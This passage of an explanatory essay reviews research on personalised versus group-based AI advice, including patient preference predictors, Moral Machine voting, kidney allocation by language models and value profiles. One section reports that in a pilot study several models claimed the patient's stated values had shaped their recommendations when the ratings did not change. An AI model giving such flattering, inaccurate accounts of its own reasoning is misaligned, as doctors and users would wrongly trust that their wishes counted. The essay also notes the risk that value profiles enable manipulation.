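Few trials seem to compare personalised with generic AI advice and then check the result, particularly in finance, health and careers. One of the closest is a marketing study, *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), in which people wrote a campaign for a fictional company that sells lab-grown meat. Some worked with a generic AI assistant, and others with one that drew on a survey and an interview about them.

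Campaigns written with the personalised assistant received quality ratings 2.4 points higher (margin of error about 0.2 to 4.6). A partly personalised assistant had no significant effect. Raters judged the campaigns, which is better evidence of quality than the users' own satisfaction would be. But the personalisation used individual answers, not just group labels, and writing an advert differs from choosing a pension or a treatment.

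The study also shows that people can't easily tell from using an assistant whether it is personalised. About 90% of those with a personalised or partly personalised assistant thought it was tailored to their preferences, but so did 72.4% of those with the generic one.

Finance would be a practical field for a better trial because some results are easy to measure. Researchers could randomly give people generic advice, advice based on their demographic group or advice based on their stated goals. They could compare the fees people pay, how well they spread their investments, and whether the risk they take matches what they said they could afford to lose. The South Korean pension experiment had a realistic choice and random assignment, but it compared two recommendations with each other rather than personalised advice with generic advice.

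## Using group preferences to decide on someone else's behalf

The people in those experiments could ignore the advice they received, but an unconscious patient can't ignore a prediction about what they would want, and someone who needs a kidney can't ignore a rule that gives it to another patient. Group preferences can help settle the outcome in such cases. A hospital might use the wishes of similar people as evidence of what a patient would have chosen, while a government or company might ask the public how to treat other people, such as the pedestrians in front of a self-driving car. Better predictions would strengthen the case for the hospital's method but would do little to justify polling the public, because most of the people polled are not the ones whose lives are at stake.

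### The patient preference predictor

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when doctors need a key one, according to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). Many have left no advance directive, a document that records their wishes for such a situation, and directives are often too vague to apply. A relative then usually decides, and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this standard combines a factual question (what the patient would have decided) with a moral claim (that this decision is the right one). A statistical model can help only with the factual question.

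In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, relatives misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of hypothetical cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, but this is hard to reconcile with the review, since guessing at random between two options would be wrong about half the time.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their demographics, health, attitudes, values and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. They would then train a model to predict people's choices from their characteristics. When a patient could no longer decide, the hospital would enter the patient's characteristics into the model and get the probability that they would want a treatment.

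Earp and colleagues illustrate this in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a young woman in a coma. If the survey showed that most young women of a similar background would not want continued tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that she would not want it either. Although Rid and Wendler planned to ask about values too, most of the later debate has treated their predictor as a demographic one.

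They suggested three roles for the prediction, which Funer and Hempeler summarise. It could be an aid to discussion between doctors and relatives, a weak default that applies unless a relative objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The role matters as much as the prediction's accuracy. In a discussion, people can weigh a wrong prediction against what else they know about the patient, but under a strong default, an unusual patient's family would have to prove that the patient was unusual. A later proposal went further and would have an "autonomy algorithm" decide instead of the family if a patient had no legally authorised surrogate.

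### How accurate the predictions are

Starke, Jox and colleagues built the first version based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did. Accuracy reached 70.6% on average when the researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

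This is a smaller achievement than it may seem, because most older people in Switzerland want resuscitation. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analysed 1,469 responses from the same survey programme in 2019 and 2020, and 65.2% of people said they wanted it. If the share was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, a rule that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The best result would then improve on that rule by about five patients in every hundred. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it is a more demanding test than the comparison with partners.

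Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose 65 of 100 patients want resuscitation and 35 do not. The table compares the simple rule with two imaginary predictors, each right for 71 patients.

| Method | Right | Resuscitated against their wishes | Not resuscitated although they wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always resuscitate | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Predictor A | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Predictor B | 71 | 9 | 20 |

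A hospital might accept predictor A and reject predictor B, or reject both because a patient who dies against their wishes can't correct the mistake. Knowing that the accuracy is 71% doesn't help the hospital choose. As with the two colleges in the earlier example, using a group's label harms the minority in the group whom it doesn't fit.

People's recorded wishes may also depend on mistaken beliefs. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old who is resuscitated outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to reject resuscitation, after adjustment for social, regional and health factors. Knowing the odds may have changed their minds, or people who had already decided against resuscitation may have read more about it. If knowing the odds did change their minds, a perfect predictor of survey answers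 would still reproduce many choices that people would not have made with better information, and those choices would score badly for decision quality.

Patients' wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, though they didn't necessarily reverse their view on any particular treatment. If just 10% of patients, at random, later reversed a yes-or-no wish, a prediction that was 70.6% accurate at the time of the survey would be only about 66% accurate when the hospital needed it. Such changes also make relatives' predictions less accurate, although a relative may have heard the patient's latest view.

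A study from August 2026 that used dilemmas to train a predictor reported a higher accuracy, 81.7%, but it had only 12 pairs of patients and relatives. If accuracy typically varied by 15 points from one patient to another, the margin of error would be nearly ten points either way. Twelve patients are also too few to show whether a method works equally well for different ages or religions. The 81.7% isn't directly comparable with the Swiss figure either, because some treatment choices are much easier to predict than others.

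Testing a predictor on the patients it is meant for is harder still. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that these patients can't confirm the prediction, and that some will die as a result of the decision. Those who recover may have been changed by their illness, and so give a different answer than they would have given before it. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical cases, or study people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. Both are substitutes for testing the patients themselves, but any method of predicting their preferences has this problem, including asking a relative.

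The idea of a patient preference predictor first appeared in 2007, but by 2025 no hospital had adopted one in routine care, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes this more to the predictors' design than to their accuracy. Researchers have mostly imagined a predictor as an automatic advance directive that produces a few general preferences for use in any situation. After a severe brain injury, however, doctors and relatives make a series of urgent decisions as the patient's outlook changes, and a general preference may not settle any of them.

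### Whether group data can respect a patient's autonomy

Suppose the predictor is right that S would have refused tube feeding. Some critics say that acting on the prediction would still fail to respect her, because the prediction is based on what other young women want and not on her own values or reasons. This objection is about the kind of evidence used, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't resolve it. S may have had reasons that no demographic model contains, such as her faith or the way her grandmother died. She may also have cared about how others made the decision, and preferred her sister's mistaken guess to a correct prediction based on a survey.

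Many patients might care more about the result than about how it was reached. If a predictor were more accurate than relatives, refusing to use it would mean giving more people treatment they didn't want, to protect them from a method they might not have minded. Rid and Wendler argued that many patients would accept such a tool. Asking patients in advance would establish whether each of them did, but the same conversation could also cover which treatments they would want.

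Funer and Hempeler give a related argument that also applies to predictions from personal data. They say an advance directive is better than a prediction for two reasons. It is stronger evidence, since the patient actually formed and expressed the preference. By writing it, the patient also makes a choice and authorises others to follow it, whereas a prediction only estimates what they would have chosen.

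This is a good argument for helping more people to write directives, but a weaker one against using predictors when a patient hasn't written one, because a relative's guess isn't the patient's act either. In the hierarchy Funer and Hempeler describe, both belong to the second-best standard, which relies on what the patient presumably wanted. If nothing is known about the patient's values, the standard becomes what a reasonable person would prefer, which is also a judgment about people in general.

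Predicting a patient's preferences could be useful even if it did nothing for their autonomy. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) rejects the idea that respecting autonomy just means delivering the right treatment, but suggests that prediction tools might honour a patient's individual identity and ease the burden on relatives. Relatives often feel guilt and doubt after such decisions. A prediction could relieve some of that, or make it worse for a relative who overrules it.

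### The personalised predictor and Marchegiani's dilemma

In their 2024 paper *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, Earp and colleagues tried to meet the autonomy objection. They proposed fine-tuning a language model on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions. The model would answer questions about treatment as a kind of "digital psychological twin". Because its predictions would come from the patient's own words and choices, they should reflect the patient's values more directly than a survey of similar people would. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the 2026 defence of this proposal.

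The defence acknowledges that a detailed prototype is still unfinished. It calls the Swiss models a preliminary prototype, but those models learned from survey answers and did not read anyone's emails. It also cites a study by Park and colleagues in which language models given interviews with real people predicted those people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. This means the models matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later, so the share of answers the models got right was lower than 85%.

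In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) adds that Park and colleagues put the interviews directly into the prompt. A model trained on years of messages would not have the relevant passage in its prompt and might do worse.

Her main argument is a dilemma. Defenders of the personalised predictor want its answers to be accurate and also to rest on evidence from the individual. Either the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, or they don't:

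- If they do, the model is unnecessary, because doctors and relatives could read the statements themselves. It is also worse than reading them, since training removes the context. A remark about "pulling the plug" counts the same whether the patient wrote it to a doctor last month or as a joke ten years ago.
- If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data. It might have learned, for example, that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if that prediction were right, it would rest on group data, like the original predictor. It would also be more misleading, because it could be written in the patient's own style.

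Earp and colleagues suggested giving extra weight to the most significant material during training. Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which material is significant can read it themselves. She proposes a patient preference retriever, which would search the patient's records and show the relevant statements word for word, with their date, source and context. It would group them by whether they support or oppose a treatment, and relatives and doctors would make the decision.

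The dilemma is a good objection to a system that imitates a patient using unrelated emails, but it leaves out cases where the records contain many weak clues and no clear statement of the patient's wishes. A patient may have complained about a short hospital stay, refused painkillers twice and admired a friend who kept working through chemotherapy. None of these settles a decision about dialysis, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. Marchegiani could answer that a model can interpret such clues only because it has learned from other people. She cites Mertes, who similarly argues that AI can make only group-level inferences about an individual.

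If someone has made enough choices of the same kind, a model can learn from those choices alone, without data about anyone else. Earp and colleagues' proposal includes inviting people to make hypothetical treatment choices for this purpose, and the kidney experiment described below shows that a similar approach can work. But patients have to make these choices while they still can, and they could use the same appointment to write an advance directive. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the model draft a directive for the patient to correct and approve.

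Relatives would still have to interpret what the retriever found, and they might do that badly. It would also find nothing for many patients. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* notes that young people injured in accidents may never have expressed a preference about treatment. For them, the choice is between group data, a relative's impression and a doctor's view of their best interests.

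### The Moral Machine

In all these cases, the aim is to follow the patient's own wishes, and the group's preferences are only evidence of those wishes. When a decision affects other people, even a perfect prediction of what the public wants would not settle whether the public should get it.

The largest collection of such public preferences comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked who should die. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios randomly varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected people's choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing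 humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

The researchers grouped 130 countries by their average preferences and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin American countries, along with France and some places under French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women.

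Nearly half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religious views. None of these characteristics reversed any of the main preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly. If a car had to choose between two pedestrians who differed only in sex, men and women would therefore vote for the same rule. Differences in strength matter more when factors conflict. Two countries that both prefer to spare the young could still disagree about whether to spare one child or two pensioners.

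The visitors were not a representative sample of the world or of any country. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, so the votes on whether to spare elderly people came mostly from younger adults.

### Turning votes into a rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people to show how a machine could act on such votes. Their method, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, works in three steps after the votes are in:

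1. For each voter, it finds the weights that best explain their choices. The score of an outcome is

   score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

   where each *x* is a feature, such as the number of children saved, and each *β* is the weight the voter gives it.
2. It averages the weights over all voters.
3. In a new situation, it uses the average weights to score each possible outcome and picks the highest.

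The machine can therefore decide cases on which nobody has voted. But averaging has consequences that voters may not expect. Suppose two pedestrians differ only in age, and 60 of 100 voters give youth a weight of +1 while the other 40 give it −1. The average is +0.2, so the car spares the younger pedestrian every time, not 60% of the time. If the 40 choose more consistently, so that their weight is −2, the average becomes −0.2 and the car always spares the older pedestrian, even though most voters prefer to spare the younger one.

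*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman and colleagues, 2020) uses votes more cautiously. Some people who want to give a kidney to a relative are not a biological match, and an exchange program swaps donors between these donor-patient pairs. The algorithm first finds the plans that allow the most transplants. It uses the public's priorities, which favoured younger patients and those who drank less, only to break ties between those plans. The votes can't reduce the number of transplants, but a particular patient can still miss out on a kidney because of them.

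The main argument for voting is that a machine needs some rule, and people don't agree on the correct moral principles. Without a vote, engineers might decide according to their own preferences. Awad and colleagues make the more modest argument that governments should know when a rule will strike most people as wrong. They do not say that governments must follow the public.

A majority's preference doesn't justify ranking lives by age or status. Moral Machine visitors tended to spare people of high social status, such as executives, over homeless people. That preference gives a homeless person no reason to accept a greater risk of death. Rules against discrimination exist partly to protect people from such majorities, and a larger or more representative vote would not solve this problem. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features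 such as age or sex in unavoidable accidents.

The votes may not even show that people want such rankings. The website made visitors choose who would die and gave them no way to say that the lives counted equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) offered an option to treat people equally, most respondents took it. GPT-4o also usually took such an option when Khan and colleagues tested how it valued lives in different countries.

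Age can sometimes count for reasons other than group preferences. The American system for allocating kidneys from dead donors uses age, diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis to estimate how long a patient would live with the organ. An older patient may dispute how much weight this estimate deserves, but the argument is about medical benefit, and its strength doesn't depend on how the public votes.

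### Who gets the kidney

Language models tend towards certain choices in these decisions, whether or not anyone intended it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that they favoured an equal distribution of resources over the benefit to an individual patient. It did not compare the models with clinicians or families, so it can't show whether people would agree.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with those people had made in earlier studies. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney. In one set, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependants. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people that a younger patient or a lighter drinker should get the kidney, but not about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer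 patients with fewer dependants. It also changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 cases when the researchers swapped the order of the descriptions.

People's choices varied far more than any single model's. Across the 14 cases, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. When the researchers added an option to flip a coin, the models rarely chose it, and people chose it significantly more often. A hospital that consulted one of these models would get a firm answer even on questions that divide the public.

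The models also weighed the factors more rigidly than people did. When patients differed in age, drinking and general health, people usually put age first but made exceptions, for example if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek's models almost always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health.

A further experiment tested whether a model could learn one person's priorities. Each of 132 people had made 40 choices between random pairs of patients. The researchers gave a language model 20 of a person's choices as examples and asked it to predict the other 20. For comparison, they trained two simple models for each person on the same 20 examples. One was a decision tree, which predicts each choice from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the patients, and the other was a small neural network. The table shows the percentage of choices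 that some of these models predicted correctly.

| Model | No examples | 20 examples | 20 examples, with a coin-flip option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% | 76.1% |

The 20 examples contained enough information to predict a person's choices fairly well, but the prompted language models used little of it. Four of the eight tested, including GPT-4o, got worse in the two-option version. A chatbot that has seen many of a user's decisions may therefore fail to learn what the user cares about. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

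The study also allows a rough comparison between group and individual preferences. In a separate test, the researchers trained the same two kinds of simple model on the pooled choices of all 132 people, 30 from each, to learn the group's preferences. The group neural network was right 76.6% of the time, about six percentage points less than networks trained on only 20 of the person's own choices. The group decision tree did about one point better than the individual trees. The tests covered different numbers of choices, so small gaps mean little. Much of what a person would choose in this task is evidently what most people would choose, and a model has to learn efficiently to benefit from the individual differences that remain.

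Training on the group's choices helped language models too. Qwen3 14B rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, about level with the simple models. It and three other trained models also started to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip.

In other research, language models seem to learn from examples, but they may be learning only what the average patient wants. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues explain in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the earlier data came from people with similar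 preferences. GPT-4 could therefore do well without learning how one patient differs from the rest, which is much harder.

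## Using stated values in place of demographic labels

In the kidney experiment, a small neural network could predict most of a person's choices after learning from 20 earlier ones. An AI adviser could learn about a user in the same way, or ask what matters to them. Both methods replace a guess based on a group label with evidence about the person. The personalised patient preference predictor applies the same idea to patients who can no longer answer. The adviser must still turn a few choices or statements into suitable advice, which current models do unevenly.

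### Writing a value profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, describe each person with a value profile, a short list of the values that seem to explain their past judgments. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers randomly split a person's ratings into two sets.
2. A language model called the encoder reads the first set and lists values or beliefs the person may hold. Its instructions allow speculation but ask for general beliefs that could apply to other questions.
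3. Another model, the decoder, reads this list and a question from the second set, and gives a probability for each possible answer.
4. The researchers compare these probabilities with the person's real answers. They train the decoder on half of the people and test it on the other half.

Suppose someone has said that it is fine to ride a motorcycle without a helmet and wrong for a city to ban large sugary drinks. From these ratings, which I invented, the encoder might write that the person strongly believes in individual liberty. The paper includes a similar profile, for which the decoder gave a 92% probability that the person would judge it moral to choose not to get a vaccine. For a profile that put the collective good above individual needs, it gave a 94% probability that the person would judge the same choice immoral.

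The same two ratings could come from someone who just likes motorcycles and cola. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several values may explain a person's ratings and that the encoder may choose between them arbitrarily. But the profile is in plain language, so the person could read it and correct a mistake.

### How much a profile tells the model

To compare profiles with demographics, the researchers measured how much each improved the decoder's predictions:

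usable information = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss for one answer, measured in nats, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the decoder gave to the person's real answer. This penalises a profile heavily when it leads the decoder to a confident mistake. In the vaccine example, if the decoder gives "moral" and "immoral" 40% each without a profile, the loss is 0.92 for either answer. With the liberty profile, the loss falls to 0.08 if the person answers "moral", but rises to 3.91 if they answer "immoral", which the decoder gave only 2%.

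The table shows the results for the four larger datasets. The last column is the information in the profile divided by the information in the ratings.

| Task | Demographics | Value profile | Person's own ratings | Share kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American political opinions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
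| Moral judgments | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings, and on hate speech and toxicity they held far more of it than demographics did. Accuracy improved more modestly. On hate speech, the decoder was right 70.5% of the time with no information about the person, 70.7% with demographics and 74.8% with a profile.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks because each "rater" in that dataset was a single value, right or duty. A short description of values could easily capture such a rater, but real people are harder to summarise.

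Demographics outperformed profiles only on political opinions, mostly because the demographics included ideology and party. These labels partly express values, since someone who calls themselves a conservative has already stated some of theirs. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats and party 0.069, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex.

A poor profile can lead to worse predictions than no profile. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote the profiles in the table. When smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles instead, the decoder predicted toxicity ratings worse than it did with no information about the person.

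### Choosing the values that matter for a question

A person's values may be stable while their preferences change from one question to the next, and *VIBE-Bench* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of personalisation. Someone who cares about security may want a low-risk pension and an adventurous holiday. The system therefore has to work out which values are relevant to each question.

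Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, do this with a simple score:

score = importance of the value to the user × relevance to the question

A 57-item questionnaire measures how important each of 19 values is to the user. Importance is positive if the user rates the value above their own average. A language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt includes the two values with the highest scores, along with relevant values that the user considers unimportant.

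The researchers tested this on dilemmas written by a language model, using questionnaire responses from 152 Americans. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the user's values and the values expressed in the advice was 0.131 with no information about the user and 0.133 with their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. The full list of values raised it to 0.292, and selecting the relevant ones raised it to 0.372. Adding training for particular values raised it to 0.522. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tested only with prompts, showed the same pattern.

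Demographics were almost useless in this study, but it provides weaker evidence of how much values help. Another model judged which values the advice expressed, and nobody used the advice to make a decision. People rated some of the answers for how strongly they expressed the relevant values, and selecting those values raised the ratings only from 4.44 to 4.62 out of 6. The method worked least well for users who cared most about power, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the models' cautious, prosocial defaults.

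### When a patient states a preference

Advice can mention a person's values without changing much because of them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested this with two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

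Each case ended with one of 12 statements or with no stated preference. The statements took opposite positions on six subjects: length versus quality of life, risk, cost, natural treatments, the burden of treatment, and how much the patient wanted to decide for themselves. Four models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. For eight statements, Basu specified in advance whether the rating should rise or fall. The table combines results for both cases.

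| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Statements with the expected change | Statements with no change in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 12 |

The average changes are 13% to 27% of the largest possible change, which is four points. (The paper also gives 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by four twice.) Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations were 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude's or Gemini's. In these two cases, the choice of model therefore affected the recommendation more than the patient's stated preference typically did.

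All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini also always reported that the values had influenced the recommendation, even when the patient's statement left the rating unchanged. A doctor who relied on these reports could wrongly think that the patient's wishes had made a difference.

Some of these reports may still have been true. A request for a simple plan could change the number of appointments without making treatment less aggressive. Claude and Gemini also started at 2, so they had little room to recommend gentler care, and four of their five failures to make the expected change were on statements that called for gentler care. Nobody asked doctors how far each recommendation should have moved, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations. The study is a pilot, with two cases and one run of each.

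Basu also tested six revisions to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Telling the model to score each treatment against the patient's values increased the number of expected changes from four to five out of eight, as did telling it to report its own default leanings first. Telling it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change. None of the differences was statistically significant.

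### When a wish conflicts with a custom

A user's stated wish can also conflict with what people around them expect. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built 318,720 test cases from such conflicts. For example, a dinner guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host, and the model must choose which to follow.

Mistral 7B chose the wish over the custom in fewer than 1% of cases, OLMo 2 7B in 2%, Qwen3 4B in 14%, DeepSeek 7B in 16%, Llama 3.1 8B in 33% and GPT-5.4-mini in 36%. Another comparison in the paper puts Llama above 70%, so the exact figures are unreliable, but Mistral is near zero in both. Mistral usually chose the custom even when both guest and host preferred to ignore it.

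Advice to follow a custom can be good, and a real adviser could suggest a compromise. But the reason for a wish made little difference to the models' advice. On average, they allowed 23.5% of wishes based on serious concerns, such as health or privacy, and 24.4% of those based on minor convenience. The researchers sorted the wishes by keyword, so some may be in the wrong category.

The models also accepted personal wishes more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones, and least often when the person came from the country where the scene took place. A Pakistani user who dislikes a Pakistani custom might therefore get less support than a visitor would. This would be stereotyping in the narrow sense, because the user has already said what they want.

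People disagree about their own customs. In a survey of 200 people in five countries, participants agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own country. The models were poor at identifying which cases divided people, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

### Getting to know a new user

A system can use stated values only after the user has stated them. People rarely describe their preferences without being asked, and chatbots are not good at asking. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 29% of attempts to ask led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic one.

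Their own system, CAPE, first learns which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer is evidence about both. CAPE then asks whichever question should reveal most about the user's other preferences. With up to five questions, its answers matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by trial and error. However, the users were simulated, and the preferences concerned how to explain an answer rather than what to choose.

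*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to the World Values Survey answers of real people in Britain and the United States. After an average of about eight questions out of 131, the system had 94% of the benefit of a full set of answers. But the paper's other figures suggest that even the full set improved predictions by only about three percentage points.

Asking more questions creates its own problem, because people answer long surveys carelessly. Xu and colleagues also point out that values predict behaviour only modestly. For example, a student who sincerely values independence may still choose the college nearest home.

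A chatbot could instead infer values from ordinary conversations. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this also made predictions less homogenised. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested the approach with 20 people who had exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. The inferred values matched the participants' questionnaires moderately well, but the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. This may be because people talk to a chatbot more about their plans than about customs they take for granted.

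### Combining a group label with a person's answers

An adviser can start from a group's average and move away from it as the person provides evidence:

estimate = *w* × average of the person's answers + (1 − *w*) × group mean

The best weight is *w* = *nV* ÷ (*nV* + *E*). Here *n* is the number of answers, *V* is the variance of true preferences within the group, and *E* is the variance of the error in a single answer. Vague or inconsistent answers have a large *E*, so they get less weight.

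In the earlier example about staying close to home, group A's mean was 6, group B's was 4, and the variance within each group was 9. Suppose the error variance of one answer is also 9, and a student's answers average 8.

| Number of answers | Weight on the student's answers | Estimate if in group A | Estimate if in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 7.5 | 7.0 |
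| 9 | 90% | 7.8 | 7.6 |

The label makes a difference of two points at first and 0.2 after nine answers. With a clearer question, whose error variance is 1, the student's first answer would get 90% of the weight. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it won't correct for someone who exaggerates every time.

A demographic label is therefore a reasonable starting guess if the groups actually differ on the matter, the adviser can't easily ask the user, and the user can spot and correct a mistake. Mistakes are easier to spot and correct in a first list of films than in a pension recommendation.

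An estimate of a person's values can start from the average for everyone rather than the average for a demographic group. Xu and colleagues' system sometimes moves its estimate towards that overall average, using a weight chosen on separate data. A system can also give too much weight to evidence about the individual. On one of their datasets, personalising lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions where the person agreed with the majority.

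### Persuasion and privacy

A record of someone's values is useful to anyone who wants to influence that person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept that their method could be used this way, and suggest telling users when a system has tailored its advice to their values. Telling them may not protect them much, since participants in the stock-ranking experiment noticed the tailoring and still changed their rankings more often.

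People may also trust such a system too readily. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 13 of 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values after seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead them.

Deleting religion and party from a profile would not keep them private, because a record of someone's values can reveal things they never disclosed. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people by their value profiles, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the profiles had been written without political labels. In Xu and colleagues' study, the system's adaptations differed mainly by how religious and traditional people were. This difference also correlated at 0.49 with British participants' scores on a moral questionnaire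 that the system had not been given.

The methods that need only a few questions can reduce how much data a company collects, but they work by inferring people's answers to questions they weren't asked. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should use a value profile only with informed consent that the user can withdraw. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles so they can choose what to reveal.

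A system could also store which of a few shared profiles fits a user best. For political opinions and toxicity, eight shared profiles predicted people's answers about as well as individual profiles did. A shared profile would contain less personal detail, but one shared mainly by conservatives would still reveal a user's politics.

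## When identity may shape an answer: fairness tests, law and design

Even when a system knows a user's values, it must still decide when their identity should affect an answer. A student who has explained what she wants from a university may still need to hear about a scholarship for women. Two standards of fairness conflict here. Under invariance, an answer should stay the same if only the user's identity changes. Under difference awareness, some questions call for treating groups differently, and a system that treats everyone alike gets them wrong.

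A chatbot should clearly give every user the same answer for the factorial of six. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that the same should hold for company policies, warranty cover and insurance terms. A chatbot might explain these in a friendlier tone to one customer than to another, but the terms should be the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives an example where the answer should vary. The American military draft applies to men but not to women, so an 18-year-old who asks whether they could be drafted needs an answer that depends on their sex.

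### Testing for sameness

The usual check for invariance is the counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes only the identity in a request and compares the answers. If the answer is a yes or a no, the researcher can count how often it flips. For lists, a common measure is the Jaccard similarity:

overlap = items on both lists ÷ different items on the two lists combined

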